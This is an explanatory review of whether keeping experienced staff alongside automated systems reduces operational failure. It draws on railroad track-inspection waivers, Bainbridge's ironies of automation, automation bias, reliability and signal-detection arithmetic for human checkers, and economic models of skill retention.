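# Whether keeping experienced staff alongside automated systems reduces operational failure

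## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations that automate a task have to decide what to do with the people who used to do it. *Retention* means keeping experienced people in the work after automation, in any role. It costs wages and training, and the usual argument for it is that it lowers the rate or cost of operational failure. *Operational failure* means errors, outages, defects or accidents at a service or plant that reach customers, patients or the public. The alternative is *full automation*, in which the system produces the final result and no person checks it or stands ready to take over.

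American railroads face a version of this decision over track inspection. Federal rules generally require people to inspect certain tracks by eye at least twice a week. Railroads now also run automated inspections, using cameras and lasers on a locomotive or railcar to measure the track as the train passes. According to Aii's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, the industry asked to cut visual inspections to twice a month, and the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, allowed a cut to once a week. The waiver allowing this runs for five years, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). The freight railroad CSX planned to start using it on 1 July 2026, according to a union notice quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track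 inspections following government waiver* (2026).

Railroads say that safety improved in long tests with fewer human inspections, as The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reported. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's decision letter (2025), their evidence is mainly a fall in the defects that the measuring equipment records, and they add that the waiver would let them move inspectors to higher-risk areas. The track workers' union replies that track geometry, which the equipment measures, accounts for only a fraction of possible defects. In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, its president, Cardwell (2025), called the cut in inspections a serious safety risk. Both sides could be right, because the count of geometry defects leaves out cracked or loose parts that only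 a person would have seen.

### What a retained person can do

Suppose a railroad keeps its veteran inspectors, and one of them checks the measuring car's reports for mistakes before anyone acts on them. That inspector is a *checker*, a retained person who reviews the system's output while the system is working. A checker can stop a wrong result before it reaches the public, but only if it looks wrong to someone in the checker's position.

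A *fallback* does the work when the system fails, is unavailable or meets a case outside its range. Inspectors who cover the line while the measuring car is in the workshop are a fallback, and so are inspectors who look for defects that lasers do not pick up. A fallback can keep a service going through an outage, but nobody will call on it if the system goes wrong unnoticed.

Experienced staff can also work as designers or trainers of the system, choosing what it measures, setting its thresholds and correcting the examples it learns from. One correction then applies to every later case. Designers can also look for faults that no one checking individual cases could see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455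 hospitalisations, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Adding more clinicians to check alerts would not have helped much, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the miss rate that way.

### Which comparison answers the question

Judging whether retaining experienced staff works requires distinguishing four kinds of performance: the person alone, the system alone, the two together, and the person after the system is lost. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments, names two of the possible results. *Augmentation* means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that together they do better than either does alone.

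Augmentation is not enough to show that keeping experienced staff reduces failure. Suppose an inspector alone misses 10 defects in 100, the system alone misses 4, and the two together miss 6. The vendor can truthfully say that its system improves inspectors' work. But the firm already has the system, so its alternative to keeping the inspector is the system alone, which misses fewer defects than the two together.

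Synergy, where the pair does better than either one alone, is a stricter test than the firm needs. Suppose the inspector alone misses 3, the system alone misses 8 and the pair misses 5. The pair shows no synergy because it does worse than the inspector, but keeping the inspector still cuts the misses from 8 to 5. (The firm may also have automated too early, though that is a separate decision.) A checker is therefore worth keeping if the pair does better than the system alone by enough to cover the checker's cost.

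A trial that Sánchez reviews shows why the automated system's score alone matters. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so comparing only the two groups of physicians would have understated what the model could do. The trial used six written cases rather than live patients, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Later models raise the standard that a human checker has to beat.

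Most experiments do not measure the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171, about 9%, came with a result for the AI by itself. The other 91% can show only augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish how collaboration affects skill retention or organisational performance.

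*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task without the automated system. The firm should judge a fallback by their current unaided performance, because an inspector who was excellent in the last year before automation may have become worse since. This loss of unaided performance after a period of working with automation is called *deskilling*. The firm should also compare the fallback with whatever it would otherwise have during an outage, which might be a contractor, a new hire or nobody.

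### Routine running, interruptions and experience

An *interruption* is a period when nobody can use or trust the automated system. Failures during an interruption need a separate account from failures in routine running, because the same person can be very useful in one and of little use in the other. A checker who finds almost no errors in a year can still be valuable when the system goes down for two days. Conversely, one person may be able to review the output of a system that replaced fifty people, but can't do the work of fifty when the system stops. A firm that counts a few checkers as its fallback has probably not worked out how much of the work they could do.

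Whether retained staff need to be experienced is a separate question, because anyone can do some of the work, such as stopping a machine or telephoning customers. The case for keeping veterans in particular rests on their judgement, and there is some evidence that this judgement makes a difference mainly when the system is wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, very experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3% of the time and inexperienced readers 79.7%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 19.8%, so even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. A manager who looked only at cases where the system was right would see almost no difference between the two groups. The experimenters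 made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a system in clinical use would produce, so the size of the drop in accuracy does not carry over to a hospital.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators to eliminate human error. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places the best-known reply in that context. That reply, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), deals mainly with process plants and draws some examples from aircraft cockpits.

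Her argument starts with designers, who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble. Operators are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over is rarer and harder than the work that was automated.

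The easy work that automation took over had also kept operators in practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills like this fade without use, so after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. They also have trouble telling whether a problem comes from the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and operators build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained under manual control, which later operators would never have had the chance to acquire.

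The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, and they often have little time to find out what state the plant is in.

Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the firm installed it to decide faster and use more information than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

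Even so, she did not advocate full automation, and thought the operator's contribution might become more crucial as control systems advanced. She recommended giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, although no simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She also described two cases where a process should not rely on a person as the fallback. A process that can stop safely and cheaply should shut itself down, and a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response because a person would be too slow.

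The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and contains no failure rates for plants with and without veterans. Its point about time pressure is weaker outside process control and transport, because a claims reviewer or a track inspector usually has more time than a plant operator in an emergency. Its point about lost practice applies however much time the person has. The "impossible task" arises when a person repeats the computer's judgement from the same data, so it applies less to an inspector who can see a loose bolt that the lasers missed.

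### Automation bias and situation awareness

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's wrong output, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, an inspector might sign off a false reading, or walk past a broken fastening because the car reported that stretch clean. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found the bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it persists with newer AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. This is a concern for any firm whose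 checkers can approve with one click but must fill in a form to object.

*Situation awareness* is a person's current picture of what a process is doing and where it is heading. Even a fully practised operator can lack it. Bainbridge observed that operators in manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely cause was that people had moved from actively working on the task to passively taking in information, and they found that how much control people kept made a large difference. A firm can therefore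 keep a skilled person as a fallback and still lose time in an interruption if that person has spent the day on other work.

### What the kinds of evidence can settle

A direct test would take many similar operations, randomly assign some to keep their veteran staff and others to let them go, and count outages and other failures for years. The evidence that follows is less direct, and each kind misses something. Sánchez points out that researchers usually choose the size of clinical trials to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm. Accident investigators arrive after a failure, so they seldom see the cases in which a veteran prevented one. Companies that bring people back, as Ford did with veteran engineers, attract more attention than companies whose layoffs are uneventful.

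| Kind of evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability theory | How far a check or fallback would cut failures, given how often person and system miss the same fault | How often they do so in a real workplace |
| Economic models | When keeping skill pays, under stated assumptions | Whether real firms fit the assumptions |
| Experiments and trials | Whether the pair beats the system alone on a given task | What happens after years of use, or once the system is gone |
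| Studies of skill retention | Whether unaided performance falls, and how fast | Whether the fall leads to operational failures |
| Natural experiments and workforce records | What losing experienced people does to real outcomes, if something unrelated caused the loss | Whether the effect is the same where a system does most of the work |
| Safety records of operations that removed staff | Whether failures rose or fell afterwards | How much other changes at the same time contributed |
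| Accident investigations | How people and automation failed together in a particular case | How often people prevent accidents |
| Company reversals and surveys | That some firms regretted cuts, and the reasons they give | How common regret is, and whether failures actually rose |

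## The arithmetic of human checks and human fallback

Engineers use reliability theory to calculate how often a whole system fails from how often its parts do. Its simplest rule is that the miss rates of independent checks multiply, which is a strong reason to keep a human checker. Suppose an automated inspection system meets 1,000 faults and misses 2% of them, or 20. A checker who misses 20% of faults then goes over everything the system passed. If the two miss faults independently, only 4 of the 1,000 get through (0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004). Even this fairly careless checker prevents four-fifths of the failures, and a second similar one would reduce the 4 to about 1.

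Independence means that the checker is no worse at spotting the faults the system missed than at spotting any others. If the checker instead misses 80% of the 20 faults the system missed, 16 get through, and the checker prevents 4 failures instead of 16. This checker could still have an overall miss rate of 20%, by missing those 16 and another 184 of the remaining 980. A firm that tested its checkers on a representative sample of faults would therefore measure 20%, multiply that by the system's miss rate, and expect 4 failures when it would get 16. It needs the checker's miss rate on the faults that the system misses, and a representative sample contains very few of those.

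### Why people and systems miss the same faults

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general rule for people who read mammograms with a computer tool that marks suspicious regions. If the reader and the tool search separately, the share of cancers that both miss is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the example above, the product is 0.004 and the covariance is 0.012. The covariance can also be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer cancers than the product alone predicts. A tool that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest can therefore be very useful, even if it is much worse than they are at detecting the rest. Similarly, a human checker with a poor overall score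 can still be worth keeping for the cases the system gets wrong.

Difficult cases account for much of the overlap between human and machine errors. In a numerical example from Strigini and colleagues, nine in ten cancers are easy to detect, and the tool misses 7% of those and 41% of the difficult ones. When the tool has missed a cancer, the human reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. When the tool has marked the cancer, the reader misses it in 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. These figures imply that the reader misses 19% of all cancers but 46% of those the tool missed, partly because difficult cases make up a tenth of all cancers but almost two-fifths of the tool's misses.

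The example also shows how little a better tool can achieve when a person has the final say. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the rarer difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even a tool that never missed would leave it at 16.6%, because readers wrongly dismiss that share of the cancers it marks. (The hospital could not simply drop the readers, because such tools also mark many healthy regions.)

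Such overlap also occurs outside medicine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which independent teams of programmers made correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. People and AI models learn in different ways from different material, so there is some reason to expect their errors to overlap less than those of two people or two models. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats the overlap as something to measure for each pair, and warns that a badly organised review easily destroys any independence.

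A human check is no longer independent if the checker relies on the same data as the system. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, mention a reviewer and an AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Probably a more common mistake is to show the checker only the cases the system flags. Even an experienced checker will then miss every error the system misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated human review with and without the unflagged cases for food-assistance payments in the United States. With an AI that detected relatively few errors, human review of flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of the unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

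Automation bias creates dependence even when the checker has the skill and data to disagree. Strigini and colleagues compared a procedure in which the reader examines the films before seeing the tool's marks, which protects the reader's own judgement, with a faster one in which the reader looks at both together. They doubted that hospitals could ensure readers stuck to the slower procedure. Alberdi (2009) argued that over-reliance has several causes and that training and procedures do not address all of them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that assistance can raise a person's overall accuracy while making them correct fewer of the AI's errors.

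A firm can measure the overlap by having people and the system judge the same cases separately, establishing the right answers, and counting the cases that both got wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for doctors and language models. According to the paper, no current reporting standard for clinical AI is known to require this count. The count is difficult in many lines of work because nobody learns the right answers until much later.

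### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single event or process makes several components fail. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. Each had its own pumps and fluid, and the designers had considered a triple failure impossible. Similarly, when two checks on the same work miss the same fault for the same reason, the second adds little.

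Reliability analysts usually divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all its duplicates at once. In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) estimates that shared failures are typically a tenth of the total. If a unit fails 1% of the time, two independent units would fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly ten times as often. A third unit lowers the rate only to 0.10%, because duplication does not reduce shared failures.

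Jones recommends components that use different technology, come from different makers and do not share power, controls or location. The human equivalent is a checker with different training who looks at different evidence, such as a track inspector who walks the line instead of rereading the measuring car's output. Hiring a third person to reread that output is like adding a third identical component.

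### Wrong overrides

The arithmetic so far has left out that real checkers also overturn correct results. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. A checker fixes 60 of the errors but also overturns 0.1% of the 99,900 correct outputs, which adds about 100 new errors. With the 40 errors the checker missed, the total is about 140, compared with 100 without the checker.

The checker breaks even when fixes equal wrong overrides. If the system's error rate is e and the checker fixes a share f of the errors, the break-even rate of wrong overrides is f × e / (1 − e). Here that is 0.6 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.06%, which allows one wrong override in every 1,700 or so correct outputs. The allowance shrinks almost in proportion as the system improves:

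| System errors per 100,000 outputs | Errors fixed, at 60% | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.61% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.060% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.0060% |

A checker who was a net benefit last year can therefore do net harm this year without having changed. In practice, the fix rate is also likely to fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, which can increase the harm from checking very accurate output.

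An automated verifier showed the same pattern in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), where it could overrule a majority vote on several candidate plans for a workflow. It corrected 90 wrong choices and overturned 175 right ones. When researchers limited its interventions according to the margin of the vote, it corrected 38 wrong choices and overturned 39 right ones. A human checker might well do better, but would also be checking many correct outputs and few wrong ones.

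The limit loosens when a missed error does more harm than a wrong override. If it does 20 times the harm, as may be true of a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary recall, the break-even rate is 20 times higher, or 1.2% in the example. The limit also loosens when someone reviews overrides before they take effect. Suppose a colleague reviews all 160 overrides and confirms 54 of the 60 good ones and only 20 of the 100 bad ones. Errors then fall from 100 to 66. A manager can also assess a checker without these calculations by having someone adjudicate a sample of past overrides. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, the checker helps only if more than half of the overrides were right.

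A firm that concludes it needs no checker should also have evidence for that. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests completing about 3/q audits without finding an error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. In its test, q was 4.5%, which required about 67 clean audits. The AI drafter had made no natural errors in 140 briefs. A firm that can tolerate only one error in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean audits.

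### A person and a monitor with overlapping evidence

The override example treated the checker's fixes and wrong overrides as separate, but a person who overrules more readily will make more of both. *Signal detection theory* describes this link. The checker forms an impression of how wrong each output looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so the checker has to set a threshold for flagging an output. The checker's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The formula is d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs wrongly flagged), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the theory usefully separates accuracy from bias and applies equally to a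 person, a machine or the two together.

The break-even rate is demanding. Fixing 60% of errors while overruling only 0.06% of correct outputs takes a d′ of about 3.5, or about 4.1 at the tenfold lower error rate. A checker with a d′ of 1.645 who overrules 5% of correct outputs catches half of all errors. On the 100,000 outputs, that would mean 50 fixes and about 5,000 wrong overrides. If a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, this checker would do best to overrule almost nothing. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful, the checker would do best to overrule 1.3% of correct outputs in order to catch 28% of the wrong ones.

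Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alert and a person then decides. As Gan and Gan describe it, they allowed the person and the monitor to see partly correlated evidence. When the evidence is independent, the squares of the two sensitivities add. When it is correlated, the best that the two can achieve together in the standard version of the model is

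d′² = m² + (h − r × m)² / (1 − r²)

where m is the monitor's sensitivity, h is the person's and r is the correlation between the errors in their evidence. The last term is what the person adds.

Take a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 and a person with 1.645, and allow 5% false alarms. The monitor alone catches 80% of errors. With independent evidence the two together could catch 91%, which would be a good return on one salary. With a correlation of 0.5 they could catch 81%, and at about 0.66 the person adds nothing. (At still higher correlations the formula gives a gain again, but only because an ideal calculator could use the person's reading to cancel out noise that both share. No ordinary review does this.)

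Those are upper limits, and people tend to fall short of them. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people shift their threshold towards the aid's verdict, but by less than they should. This under-use of the aid makes the pair less accurate, as does over-use, known as automation bias. Gan and Gan propose testing people with the aid, people without it and the aid alone on the same cases. If the squared d′ of people with the aid is less than the sum of the other two squared values, the shortfall measures the combined loss from overlapping evidence and poor use of the aid. The test needs a lot of cases, since even with 100 faulty and 100 clean ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25.

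### Fallback needs a separate sum

A human fallback has no system output to check, so the arithmetic above does not apply. The expected failure rate is instead the average of the failure rates in routine running and in interruptions, weighted by the share of work that arrives during each.

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 outputs fall due during interruptions, and the system errs on 99 of the other 99,000. Without a fallback, all 1,000 interrupted cases fail, for a total of 1,099 failures. Now suppose retained staff can handle 600 of the 1,000 and get 5% of those wrong. Then 400 go undone and 30 are wrong, which brings the total to 529. Making the system ten times as accurate without adding a fallback would only reduce the total to about 1,010. In this example, how many cases staff can handle matters far more than their accuracy, because 400 of the 430 remaining failures during interruptions are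 cases nobody handled.

The average error rate can also hide a poor fallback. Gan and Gan simulated organisations whose staff work alongside automated tools of different quality, with the tool unavailable 20% of the time. The organisation with the best tool missed 8.8% of errors overall, while the one with the worst tool missed 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best tool missed 41.3% and the one with the worst missed 23.0%, because the former had kept less human skill. A board that saw only the overall rate would prefer the organisation with the best tool, and it might be right to, unless the errors missed during interruptions are the fatal ones.

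The weights are a weak point in this calculation because Gan and Gan assume that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the tool is working. They note that a single system change could be a common cause that both disables the tool and introduces new errors for the fallback to catch. If the miss rates in their simulation stayed the same, the organisation with the best tool would lose its overall advantage once about 40% of errors arrived during interruptions.

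Fallback staff can also lower their threshold for sending work back. In the same model, a group that catches 50% of errors unaided while sending back 5% of sound work catches 79% if it may send back 20%. For a service that can tolerate delay, working more slowly and more suspiciously during an outage may be the cheapest protection.

### How redundancy can backfire

After the September 2001 attacks, American experts urged the government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that apply to backups in general.

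An added component can fail in new ways, and some of its failures disable the other components too. Sagan gives the example of a jet in which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the remaining engines. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and the aircraft can fly on any one of them. The aircraft would then be lost on 10 of every 10,000 flights with one engine, 8 with two, 12 with three and 16 with four, so it is more dangerous with three engines than with one. Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind in choosing two engines for the 777. Wrong overrides harm a checking process in the same way, because each additional person who can overturn results adds some errors.

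People, unlike engines, may try less hard when they know there is a backup. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team in which every member checks for the same errors, checking takes effort and everyone suffers if an error gets through. Each member's miss rate rises as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole improves depends on how quickly checking gets harder as a person's miss rate falls. If each halving of the miss rate takes the same extra effort, the benefit of more checkers and the harm from their higher miss rates cancel exactly: one checker misses 4%, two miss 20% each, three miss 34% each, and 4% of errors get through every time. Under the same assumption, if an automated system halves its error rate, a single checker behind it responds by missing twice the share of errors, and no fewer errors reach the public until the checker has stopped checking altogether.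 Cheng's checkers are purely self-interested, and a professional who takes pride in the work would slacken less.

Finally, a backup can encourage people to run the operation closer to its limits. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way. Managers who had worried about a rubber seal in the cold agreed to launch after an official reminded them there was a second seal behind it, but the cold stiffened both. Others blame pressure to launch, or a culture that had gradually come to accept the risk. In an automated office, the likely result is a higher volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

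Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, cites two critics of Sagan. Yellman complained that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy when no single guard can do the whole job. The same doubt applies to a few checkers whom a firm counts as its fallback. Ghaffarzadegan also simulated a guard force as it grew. Common-mode error, which in this case was infiltration by terrorists, was enough by itself to make security fall. Shirking made the fall worse. Riskier behaviour did not make security fall by itself, but it left the system more exposed to the common-mode error. The result therefore depends on a danger that most offices do not face.

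### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of *normal accidents* after Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and in which events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a small local problem became a crisis because the operators misunderstood what their actions were doing. On this view, an extra safeguard is also an extra part, with interactions of its own, and may make the plant harder to understand. Perrow's theory gives no rates, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular checker will help, but it suggests that a checker is worth more where the work is slow and the steps are separate, as in claims handling.

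The best-known reply came from researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations* because they ran complex, fast-moving operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The organisations relied heavily on overlapping human checks. Several people followed the same operation, junior staff could stop it, and in a crisis whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. If redundancy mostly added confusion, as Perrow argued, carriers should have lost far more aircraft.

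The researchers picked these organisations because of their good records, so the studies cannot show how many others did the same things and had accidents anyway. In a history of American nuclear weapons quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan found that the record was worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and attributed the problems to limits that all organisations share. A difference in practice matters more for the decision to keep veterans. Controllers and deck crews did the work themselves every day and trained constantly, so the people making the checks were in full practice and already knew what was going on. A firm that automates the work and keeps a few veterans to watch the output has removed most of that practice.

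## Economic models of how much human skill a firm keeps

A firm can turn failure rates into a staffing decision by putting costs on them. Keeping experienced staff pays if

yearly cost of the staff < routine failures avoided each year + chance of an interruption × loss avoided in an interruption

where everything except the chance is in money.

Suppose a team costs $3 million a year and prevents no routine failures. An interruption has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the firm $80 million without the team or $20 million with it. The team would save $60 million in an interruption, which is an expected saving of $3 million a year, so the firm breaks even on average.

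Suppose the team is out of practice because it has done little of the work by hand since automation, and an interruption would therefore cost $50 million even with the team. The saving falls to $30 million, which is worth $1.5 million a year, so keeping the team now costs more than it saves.

Training can also change whether the team is worth keeping. Suppose the out-of-practice team also prevents $1 million of routine failures a year, and $500,000 a year of training would restore its old skill. Without training, the team costs $3 million a year and is worth $2.5 million. Training raises the cost to $3.5 million and the value to $4 million. The firm's best choice is to keep the team and train it, and its second best is to let the team go. Keeping the team without training it is the worst choice, although it may look like a sensible compromise.

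The chance of an interruption is usually the hardest number to find. If it is 5% a year, a firm has a 60% chance of going ten years without an interruption, and its managers could easily conclude that the danger is negligible. The rule also uses average losses, but a firm that would go bankrupt after an $80 million loss has reason to pay more than the break-even price, as people do for insurance.

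The rule treats the team's skill as fixed, but the firm partly chooses that skill when it decides how much of the work people still do. Several recent economic models deal with this choice.

### Skill as a fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two kinds of progress in AI. *Capability* is how much work the system gets right when it functions, and *reliability* is how often it functions. A coding assistant can become much better at writing code and still go down as often as before.

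In one paper's model, a firm employs workers who are less productive than its AI. In each of two periods, it chooses *engagement*, or how much of the work it routes through the worker instead of leaving to the AI. Engagement could mean deeper review or a minimum number of cases handled without AI. The paper gives the example of Shell, which has early-career employees frame a problem before using AI. Engagement reduces current output, more so for workers further below the AI's level. When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone.

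Engagement today also affects skill tomorrow. Workers lose skill when the AI does the work, and gain it when they take part. Singh and colleagues assume that engaged workers learn most when the AI fails about half the time, because they need a working system to learn from and failures to practise on. The engagement that just keeps skill steady is

γ / (γ + φπ)

where γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes, φ is the rate of learning and π is the chance that the AI fails. With the rates behind their charts (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), this comes to 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore makes skill harder to maintain as well as less often needed, which is Bainbridge's irony in a formula.

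If workers cannot move to another employer, the firm values their skill only for when the AI fails. It sets a target skill level for the second period and engages each worker just enough to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most engagement, because engagement adds more skill the further a worker is below the AI. Workers who would stay above the target without any practice get none. An automated office that followed this model would train its novices and let its veterans' skills decline towards the same adequate level.

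A more reliable AI lowers the level of worker skill the firm aims to keep. Greater AI capability in the second period does not change that level, because in that period the worker's skill affects output only when the AI is down.

### When workers can leave

The second version of the model has two identical firms that pay the same market wage for the same skill. Workers prefer the job that will build more valuable skill, so a firm can use engagement to attract them. This works best with workers just below the AI's level, because engaging them sacrifices little output and extra skill raises their future wages most. The model assumes that each step up in skill adds more to the wage than the one before. Investment can therefore shift from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. Competition for staff gives a firm a reason to keep its veterans in practice, which the need for a fallback did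 not.

Mobility can also reduce investment in skill, because workers take their skill with them when they leave. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms will not pay for general training if rivals can hire the people they train. Singh and colleagues find that mobility reduces early investment if workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches them. In one of their examples, one firm builds skill and the other builds none, and the second earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it can use the skill that the first paid for. The AI in that example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example is weak evidence that free-riding would be common with the systems firms actually use.

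Their finding that engagement can be highest at intermediate reliability calls for similar caution. In their chart, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. A firm would seldom deploy a system that bad, and above that level of reliability, further gains reduce engagement. The peak also depends on assuming that people learn from a mixture of success and failure. It weakens or disappears if they learn only from working with the AI or only from its failures.

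Firms in the model compete through skill because market wages are fixed, although Singh and colleagues report that their main results survive when firms can also offer bonuses. Other assumptions matter more for whether a firm keeps experienced staff. The model assumes that employing a worker is always profitable, so it can predict how much practice a firm gives its staff but not whether the firm dismisses them. It also assumes that each worker can take on a normal load when the AI fails, but a real firm may have kept too few people for that.

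Finally, in the model, workers who match or beat the AI keep their skill however little they practise. This assumption is doubtful for veterans, since Singh and colleagues themselves cite a fall in unaided detection among experienced colonoscopists.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

In Gan and Gan's model, staff are useful both when the automated checker works and when it fails. Each organisation chooses how much routine work to keep for practice and how much training to buy, and tries to minimise the total of these costs and the harm from missed errors. This model was used in the simulation where the organisation with the best tool missed the most errors during interruptions.

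The result comes from diminishing returns to evidence. By the model's formula, staff skilled enough to catch 50% of errors unaided, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, would catch 72% with the least informative of three checkers, while people with no training in the task would catch 47%. With the most informative checker, the figures are 99.6% and 99.1%. While that checker works, the staff's skill prevents very few errors, so the organisation has little reason to pay for it except as a fallback.

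Gan and Gan let each organisation adjust to its checker over a long period without interruptions, and then made the checker fail:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
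| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker foresees the loss of skill, bears all the harm from missed errors and has lower expected costs than it would with a worse checker. It puts little weight on interruptions because a working checker has only a 3% chance of being out of action in the next period.

Most of the difference between the organisations disappears within ten periods, because retraining starts immediately and takes effect in the next period. The weakness may be tolerable if a period is a week, but if a period is a year, the organisation is exposed for most of a decade. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any real workplace.

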